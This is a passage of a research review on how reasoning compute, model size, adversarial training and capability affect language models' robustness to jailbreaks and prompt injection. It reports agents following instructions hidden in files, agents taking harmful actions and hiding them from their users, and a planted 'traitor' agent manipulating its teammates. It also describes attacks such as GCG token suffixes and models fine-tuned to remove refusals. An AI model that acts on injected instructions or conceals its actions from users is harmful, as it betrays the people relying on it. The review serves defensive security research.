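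Defenders can also use more compute, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps on two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or warn them of an attack.

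In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 every time. The attack succeeded more often with more examples in the prompt, but for any fixed number of examples, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Malicious instructions planted in web pages gave similar results. Sometimes success rose before it fell. This happened when the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, because a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out what the attacker was asking for.

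Longer reasoning did not protect the target model much when attackers sought advice for misuse such as fraud. An attacking model that reworded its requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker often found a harmless-looking question that the target was allowed to answer, and the judge then compared that answer with the original request. Their explanation is plausible, but requests for misuse advice are much closer to what worries developers than arithmetic is.

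They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. The average number of attempts per success was 11.0, 16.8, 15.6, 15.9 and 22.6 across five levels of reasoning, from lowest to highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so it could easily be off by a fifth, and the differences between the middle levels mean little. The doubling from lowest to highest is less likely to be due to chance, but it is a modest gain against an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts.

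Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for answers produced with unusually little reasoning.

How much reasoning helps a model resist attacks seems to depend on its earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* finds that extra compute at inference adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain this pattern. Even light training on adversarial examples can therefore make later reasoning more useful.

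In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) responded to the OpenAI results by testing smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. These models also resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, provided the attacker saw only the final answer. When the attacker could read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that each extra reasoning step, like each extra attack attempt, gives the model another chance to reveal something harmful or secret, even if it finally refuses.

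## Language model size, with and without adversarial training

Commercial chatbots differ in training as well as size, so comparing them can't show how size alone affects security. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, addressed this by turning open models of many sizes into classifiers and giving them all the same training on each task. They attacked the classifiers, then adversarially trained them and attacked them again.

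### Models, tasks and attacks

The researchers fine-tuned ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The table lists each task, the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their worst run, and the number of steps allowed for the main attack when comparing model sizes.

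| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
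| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

The attack success rate here is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. Scoring doesn't require a judge, and the attacks only add nonsense to the text, which leaves the right answer unchanged.

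The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. At each step it uses the model's gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST, which doesn't need gradients, builds a 25-token ending one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions so far. A third attack tries ten random tokens at a time, up to 1,280 times.

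### What size does by itself

Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack, but not on every task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the WordLength task.

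Size improved Qwen2.5's robustness even less consistently. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen's enormous training set, partly written by larger models, narrows the differences between sizes. The results on Helpful are also hard to interpret, because a Pythia model that is right 61% of the time is barely better than guessing, and flipping its answer is weak evidence about its robustness.

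In a separate test, the researchers attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GCG to make them answer harmful requests. The success rate fell steadily as model size increased. They attribute this to the chat versions' safety training, since larger models learn more from each example. That is plausible, but the success rate covers only requests that a model refused before the attack, so it is measured on a different set of requests at each size. The smallest model initially refused only 56% of the requests, and the largest refused 98%.

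### A smoother law in attack compute

The results were much more regular when the researchers varied the attacker's compute. They plotted the odds of success against compute, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on this plot means

p/(1 − p) = c·κ^a

where p is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on one input, and c and a are constants. Unlike a plain power law, this formula keeps the rate between 0% and 100%. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 times the compute it succeeds 9% of the time, with 10,000 times 50%, and with a million times 91%. Near 100%, the share of inputs that survive falls as a power law, much like the share of requests still unbroken after many jailbreak attempts.

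The slope, a, was usually smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. In BEAST attacks on the spam classifiers, however, the slope was steeper for larger models in both families.

Attacks also consistently needed more steps to break larger Pythia models, but they needed about the same number for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger Qwen2.5 models were therefore harder to break mostly because each step took more compute.

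### Adding adversarial training

As with images, adversarial training means training the model on the most harmful inputs an attack can find. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples with GCG and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, with up to 80% from the pool and the rest clean. At a fixed strength, GCG soon stopped finding failures, so they increased the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training. To keep total compute roughly similar across sizes, they trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5.

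On several tasks, adversarial training cut attack success from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% at every model size with more rounds. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers tend to lose accuracy on clean images.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute overall, because each round uses more of it on a larger model. Models that were more robust at the start stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

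The researchers also tested how well the defence transferred to attacks they had not used in training:

- Training against GCG protected models of all sizes against the weaker BEAST, roughly in proportion to their robustness against GCG.
- Training against random tokens helped small models a little against GCG, lowering its success from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less.
- When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection. Small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
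- When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it takes so much compute.

Larger models were therefore more robust to a modest change in the attack, but moving the same ten tokens to the front of the text defeated the defence at every size.

### Attack compute against defence compute

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a line with slope s means

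attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Every model studied had a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would raise the compute the attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. To make the attacker need ten times as much compute, the defender would have to use 100 times as much. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used an unfamiliar attack.

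The slope describes how the two amounts grow, but not how often each side has to do the computation. Even the largest models' five rounds of training used over 30,000 steps of GCG to find examples, a few hundred times as many as a 128-step attack on a single email. But the defender does this only once, while the attacker has to run a new search for every input. Someone who needs to get one email past a filter is therefore in a much better position than a spammer who needs to get a million through, unless the same ending works on many emails.

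Howe and colleagues nevertheless think the defender could gain the advantage in the long run, because a developer can also use a larger model. On the spam task, the curves for larger models lie further up and to the left, so attackers need more compute for a given amount of defence. If the curves keep shifting this way, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The researchers do not estimate how large that model would have to be.

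### A preregistered reanalysis

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the published data from these experiments to measure how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the method, the code and the rule for interpreting the result before looking at any outcomes, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that gives a preferred result.

The main analysis covers Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per size. It measures how much adversarial-training compute, including the search for attacked examples, each run needed before a 128-step GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The attack's success rate also had to be at most 10% at the next checkpoint, and accuracy on clean text had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. All 16 runs met these conditions, and the compute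 they needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78.

A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for its defence. Its pretraining takes ten times as much compute, because all the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens. The defence's share of pretraining compute falls from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of examples needed for the defence falls as N^−0.42, so a model ten times as large needs 62% fewer.

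| Task | Exponent for defence compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The spam result is fairly stable. Changing the target to 5% or 20%, or weakening the attack used for testing, gives exponents between 0.47 and 0.58. When Canale fitted the law without the largest model, the law predicted that model's defence compute to within the stated margin of error. But individual runs typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8, so the margin is wide and this held-out test is easy to pass.

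A more serious problem is that the training recipe changes with size. Small models were trained for more rounds and were trained against strong attacks later, which probably raised the compute they needed and made the required compute seem to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but fitting only those gives an estimate of 0.25 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the recipe distorted the result.

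The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. When Howe's team trained against random tokens instead of GCG, no model reached the 10% target on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. No exponent can be calculated for that method within the amount of training measured.

### How both results can be true

Howe's slope favours the attacker and Canale's exponent seems to favour the defender, although both come from the same experiments. The slope applies when a developer trains the same model for longer, while the exponent applies when the developer moves to a larger model and trains it just enough to reach the same target.

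Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute for adversarial training. On the same model, with a slope of 0.5, this doubles the compute an attacker needs. With Canale's exponent of 0.60, the developer could instead protect a model ten times as large to the same standard. A 128-step attack on that model takes about ten times the compute, because each step runs the larger model. Across model sizes, attack compute therefore grows roughly as defence compute to the power 1/0.60, or 1.67, well above 1.

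This calculation favours the defender because it leaves out pretraining, which accounts for nearly all of the compute. A developer who chose a larger model only for security would use ten times as much pretraining compute to make each attack require ten times as much, so neither side would gain much of an advantage. If the developer wanted the larger model anyway, the extra security would require little additional compute. The attacker may also avoid some of the increase by optimising the attack on a smaller model.

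### Why small models can give too low an exponent

Even if 0.60 is right for models up to 2.6 billion parameters, it may be too low for larger ones. Canale proves this for any quantity that is a sum of power laws with different exponents:

B(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

B could be the total effort needed to fix several kinds of failure, where the effort for each grows as a power of N with its own exponent. On logarithmic axes, the slope at any size is then the average of these exponents, weighted by each kind's share of the total. The kinds with larger exponents take up more of the total as N grows, so the slope rises. Its rate of increase with ln N is the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. A straight line fitted to small models averages the slopes in that range, so it can't be steeper than the slope at the top of the range, and it always underestimates B for larger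 models.

For example, suppose the effort needed to fix a common kind of failure is 100 units at 10 million parameters and grows with parameter count N as N^0.3. For a rare kind, the effort is 1 unit at the same size and grows as N^1.2. The table shows a power law fitted to the first three sizes and extended to the last two.

| Parameters | Common failure | Rare failure | True total | Fitted power law | Slope at this size |
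|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 1 | 101 | 95 | 0.31 |
| 100 million | 200 | 16 | 215 | 242 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 398 | 251 | 649 | 613 | 0.65 |
| 10 billion | 794 | 3,981 | 4,775 | 1,554 | 1.05 |
| 100 billion | 1,585 | 63,096 | 64,681 | 3,940 | 1.18 |

The fitted exponent is 0.40, and the fit is within about 12% at all three small sizes, an error that could easily pass for noise. At 100 billion parameters, its prediction is 16 times too low. The exponent also wrongly implies that the effort shrinks relative to model size, when in the long run the effort grows faster than the model.

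The proof requires every term to be positive and to keep the same exponent at all sizes. If one kind of failure levels off or disappears in large models, a curve fitted to small models can give predictions for large ones that are too high instead. Canale found some upward bend in the spam data, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Canale found a clearer bend in a second experiment, which measured the compute needed to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models so that they rarely chose risky answers to questions on topics such as seeking power or wealth. The exponent was 0.48 across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and rose to 0.71 when models below 3 billion were left out, a check Canale had not registered in advance. Borkar and colleagues' memorisation rates on code bent upwards with size in a similar way. A sum of power laws could produce both patterns, but so could other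 causes, such as small models losing general ability when a developer tries to correct them.

### Reward models that don't follow the trend

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, provide another test of the effect of size. The chatbot learns to produce answers that score well, so it may learn to give bad answers if they can get high scores.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a published model family that, to their knowledge, had not been adversarially trained. They used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones. They edited a bad answer for up to 512 steps to try to make it outscore the good one. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted the attack as successful if the answer's score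 rose.

| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random typos and word changes | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible substitutions from another language model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle model was the most robust to all three kinds of editing, while inserted sentences succeeded more often as models grew. For random typos, a log-linear fit to the two smaller models predicts an attack success rate of about 32% on the largest model, but the actual rate is 84%.

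The difference is too large to be due to chance in which answers the researchers attacked, but model size may not be the cause. The two smaller models were built on Llama 3.2 and the largest on Llama 3.1, and there is only one model of each size. The result is good evidence that a larger reward model isn't necessarily safer, but only weak evidence that robustness peaks at 3 billion parameters.

Tamber and colleagues also adversarially trained their own models and, like Howe's team, found that protection against one kind of attack often failed to extend to another. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 2.33% to 0.03%, but training the model on gradient-guided swaps cut the rate only to 2.04%.

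Their results also show how much apparent robustness can depend on how much computation the attacker uses. They trained a search model, which ranks passages by relevance, to resist random typos and word changes. When the attacker ran a small search for successful edits, this training reduced the attack success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With a larger search, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%. The rates below 5% that Howe's classifiers reached were also measured at a particular attack strength, and a much longer attack would probably succeed more often.

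### How far classifiers can stand in for chat assistants

The classifier results apply quite directly to the filters that companies use to screen a chat system's prompts and answers, since those filters are classifiers too. The finding that size alone doesn't guarantee security probably also applies to assistants, because a few counterexamples are enough to establish it and the reward models provide more. The exponents are much less likely to apply to assistants. They range from 0.35 to 0.60 across four simple tasks in one model family, and they disappear when the training attack changes.

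Classifiers are also more practical to study first, because even a model with 7.6 million parameters can learn to spot spam, which allows comparisons over three orders of magnitude in size. Among Qwen's chat models, only those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack. Three models spanning less than a fivefold range of sizes provide too little data to fit a scaling law worth extrapolating.

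The attacker's task also differs. Beating a spam filter means flipping one yes-or-no decision, while misusing an assistant requires getting a long answer that is both harmful and correct. Researchers have to rely on a fallible judge to decide whether an attacker has got such an answer.

Most people attacking a chatbot write in ordinary language instead of adding strings of nonsense. In Ehghaghi's tests on Qwen2.5 chat models, larger models resisted gradient-based attacks better than smaller ones but were nearly as easy to break by rewording the request. Experiments that rely on GCG, a gradient-based attack, may therefore overstate how much size protects an assistant.

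These experiments may also understate what a well-funded developer can do. Howe and colleagues point out that methods which attack a model's internal signals, rather than search for tokens, find training examples with less compute and might shift the slope in the defender's favour. Developers can also combine adversarial training with filters and other defences, which the experiments did not test.

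## Whether more capable models are more secure

Howe's team and Canale varied a model's size and kept its task fixed. Researchers also compare security with capability, meaning a model's general skill as measured by standard benchmarks.

Greater capability can improve security or weaken it. A more capable model may be better at recognising an attack, for example by detecting that an order to forward a password came from a stranger's email and not from its user. If the attack still succeeds, the same model may be better at doing what the attacker wanted. It may also be better at attacking other models.

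### Why weak models can look safe

These effects are easy to confuse in tests of agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent accepts the attacker's instruction and then manages to carry it out, so

attack success rate = share of attacks accepted × share of accepted attacks carried out

The table shows three invented agents.

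| Agent | Attacks accepted | Accepted attacks carried out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Middling | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Strong | 13% | 95% | 12% |

A study comparing only the weak and moderately capable agents would find that capability makes agents less secure, while one comparing only the moderately capable and strong agents would find the opposite. The weak agent's low attack success rate is also of little use, because an agent that can't complete an attacker's task usually can't complete its user's task either.

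*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which highly capable chatbots refused harmful requests more consistently, while weak ones often failed to produce a harmful answer because they weren't capable enough.

### The capability gap

Panfilov's team studied how jailbreaking changes when the target is more capable than the attacker. They had language models try to jailbreak other models, in over 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets ranged from small open models to OpenAI's o3. Safety-trained models usually refuse to attack, so the researchers first removed this training from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic served only as targets.

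The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers used up to four published automated methods and kept the highest success rate for each pair of attacker and target.

An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success correlated most closely with scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, so persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. This is weak evidence because a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others.

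More capable targets were harder to attack. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score rose, then quickly once the target outscored the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%. After the researchers excluded four Llama models that did not fit the trend, an S-shaped curve explained 83% of the variation in this rate between targets (R² = 0.83).

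They then fitted a curve for each target based on the capability gap between the two models. If a and t are the attacker's and target's exam scores, written as fractions, the gap is

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

and the attack success rate p follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k × gap + b

The logarithms stretch both ends of the scale, so moving from 95% to 99% is a larger change than moving from 50% to 54%. For a typical target, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79, which gives a success rate of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable.

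Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well human attackers will do, assuming a human exam score of 89.8%. The table gives the forecast for several targets.

| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success for a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

Any attacker whose ability stays the same will therefore succeed less often as targets improve. But the success rate rises if the attacker improves. An attacker scoring 62% succeeds 31% of the time against a target with the same score. If a new open model scoring 80% takes over the attack, the success rate against that target rises to 68%. If attackers and targets improve equally, the rate stays at 31%. So the law predicts that models will become more secure only against attackers who don't improve.

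### How well the gap law holds up

The four models that broke the trend were the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which were all much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason. Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. The researchers also gave every target model the safety instructions written for Llama 2, which might have helped the Llama 2 models most. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

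These exceptions show that safety training can matter more than capability. The R² of 0.83 also overstates the fit, because the researchers chose which models to leave out after seeing the results. Four of the 29 models, about one in seven, were exceptions, so a developer can't assume that the next model will be on the curve.

Safety training also complicates the trend among the other models. Newer models tend to have both higher exam scores and more safety training, and developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for safety training. Security that comes from safety training may therefore be wrongly attributed to general ability. Exam scores are also only a rough proxy for attacking skill. An attacker got no credit for an attempt if it failed to write its prompt in the required format, so part of its measured jailbreaking skill is skill at following instructions.

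The law's curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI, which were not used to fit it. This is encouraging, but the Llama 3 curve was noticeably different, and nobody could have known beforehand which family the closed models would resemble. Every closed model also outscored every attacker, so the test covered only the low end of the curve. It doesn't show how secure these models would be against an attacker as capable as they are.

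Attacks succeeded substantially more often on a second set of requests, which asked for help with catastrophic harms, but the curve was still S-shaped.

The forecast for humans is the least certain part, since a single exam score is a poor measure of how well someone can manipulate a chatbot. People can reuse tricks from one request to the next, and they can use AI tools themselves. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people use a wider range of tactics than their four methods, and that a weak model trained specifically to jailbreak others might do better than expected from its exam score.

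### People against deployed agents

Two large public competitions tested how well people can attack leading models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran both with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the earlier one, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models over a month. The 44 scenarios gave each agent simulated tools and a policy to follow, such as keeping other patients' medical records private. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 made an agent break its policy. Every model failed in every scenario at least once. Prompt injection through outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

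The researchers also collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but quite different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but had almost no effect on o3-mini's robustness.

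The later competition dealt only with prompt injection through outside material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from its user in its final answer. In one, an agent checking someone's email had to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

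The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of breaking Opus 4.5 at least once, and about 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that count towards these rates, at least one attack succeeded in 13 for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

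Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The success rates therefore don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. They are more useful for comparing models. Participants could choose which anonymous model to attack, so effort was uneven, but Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the attack success rate for a model and the number of people who attacked it.

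Attacks that broke robust models often worked on more vulnerable ones too. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

Panfilov's forecast for human attackers already looks doubtful in this setting. According to Dziemian and colleagues, leading models now score over 90% on exams like MMLU-Pro, above the score the forecast assigns to people. Yet people broke every model in the competition. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast is for jailbreaks with about 25 attempts per request, while participants could make thousands of attempts and learn from one another.

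### What 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so more capable models were slightly more robust on average. If capability and attack success were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 30% of the time.

The observed correlation of −0.31 is too imprecise to show whether capability and security are related. With 13 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect and a mild harmful one. With so few models, a correlation has to be below −0.55 or above 0.55 to be statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would miss it about six times in ten. Reliably detecting a true correlation of −0.31 would take around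 80 models.

The 13 models also provide less information than 13 independent ones would, since three are from the same Claude generation and several others share a developer. Within that generation, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, but three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

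Testing models of similar capability can also hide a relationship. Panfilov's target models ranged from one that scored about 16% on MMLU-Pro, barely above guessing, to some of the best available. Competitions test leading models to attract sponsors and participants, and those models are much closer in capability. A correlation of −0.9 across a wide range of models would weaken to about −0.46 among models covering a quarter of that range, assuming equal scatter throughout.

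Data from 13 models are enough to show that capability alone doesn't determine security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Each model faced thousands of attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

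### Agents that do both jobs

A benchmark with a wider range of models gives almost the same correlation. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.4, as command-line agents. It combined 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, with 56 kinds of malicious instruction hidden in files and other material the agents would come across. This gave 26,220 attack runs without added defences.

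A judge model reviewed the record of each run and found that the hidden instruction had influenced the agent's actions in 19.6% of runs for the average model. Automatic checks found concrete signs of harm, such as a stolen file or an altered password, in 15.4%. The table shows results for seven of the models, along with how many ordinary tasks each completed when not under attack.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Influenced by attack | Signs of harm found |
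|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.0% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

The correlation between a model's MMLU-Pro score and the judge's figure was −0.28. The plot of this comparison omits GPT-5, a capable model that attackers influenced about three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job and followed them while also doing what the user asked. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so checking only whether the task was done would not reveal the attack.

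Comparing the two scores also helps test whether weak agents look safer than they are. Across the 18 models with results for ordinary tasks, the share of those tasks a model completed had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the judge found influence, but a correlation of 0.53 with how often the checks found signs of harm. So more capable agents were about as likely as weaker ones to be influenced by an attack, but more likely to carry it out. In the table, the checks found harm about half as often as the judge found influence for the two weakest models, and almost equally often for GPT-5.

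This weakly supports the idea that competence adds to the damage. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correlation drops from 0.53 to 0.44 and is no longer statistically significant. The two scores also sometimes disagree in the other direction, as with GPT-5.4, partly because the judge tends to miss attacks that people recognise.

Factors other than capability had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops early has less time to find a hidden instruction or act on it. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were more vulnerable on average (a correlation of about 0.5), but for any one model, longer runs were no riskier than shorter ones.

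The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Of 456 successful attacks, only 102 (22%) worked again when replayed against the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. On tasks chosen for being easy to attack, adding an explicit warning to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Differences of this size could easily hide a modest effect of capability.

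### When the attacker improves too

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) found in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* that more capable models did more harm when working in teams of agents. They built five teams, including a travel agency and a small software company, and secretly told one agent to manipulate the others into one of 238 harmful actions, such as making a purchase the user had not approved. That agent could not perform the action itself.

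Across eight models, those that did better work also tended to do more harm when attacked. When the team of agents used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at least one agent in the traitor's role succeeded in 67.6% of cases, compared with 81.7% when it used a 70-billion-parameter one. The rate was 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% with GPT-4.1.

But the traitor always ran on the same model as its colleagues, so a stronger model improved both the attack and the defence. Under Panfilov's law, the two improvements should cancel out and leave the success rate unchanged. It rose instead, perhaps because the more capable teams were also better at carrying out the harmful action.

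Other experiments in the study help separate these effects because they used a fixed malicious message, so the attacker stayed the same. When the message was in the user's instructions, it succeeded 52.0% of the time with the smaller Llama model and 64.1% with the larger. When it arrived through a corrupted tool, the rates were 27.5% and 30.9%. The larger model still did more harm, so a better attacker can't be the whole explanation, but the gap between the models shrank from 14 points with a traitor to 12 with user instructions and 3 with a corrupted tool.

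Qwen3, a reasoning model, is the clearest exception. Its overall rate with a traitor was 40.1%, the lowest of the eight models, but its results ranged from 13.0% in a team that debated exam questions to 94.6% in the travel agency, where Qwen3 was the most vulnerable model. A single security score can therefore depend heavily on which jobs the researchers choose.

### The newest company figures

System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, have more recent results than the academic studies and mostly show newer models resisting attacks better. VentureBeat reported figures from tests of web-browsing agents in Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available.

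Safeguards made an even bigger difference. They cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, a 63-fold reduction, compared with about 9-fold between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The rate for a model without safeguards may therefore be a poor guide to the security of the product people use.

Progress has been steadier on some tests than on others. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 ranked between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark.

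A better score on those benchmarks could partly reflect training on similar attacks, because Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its own models.

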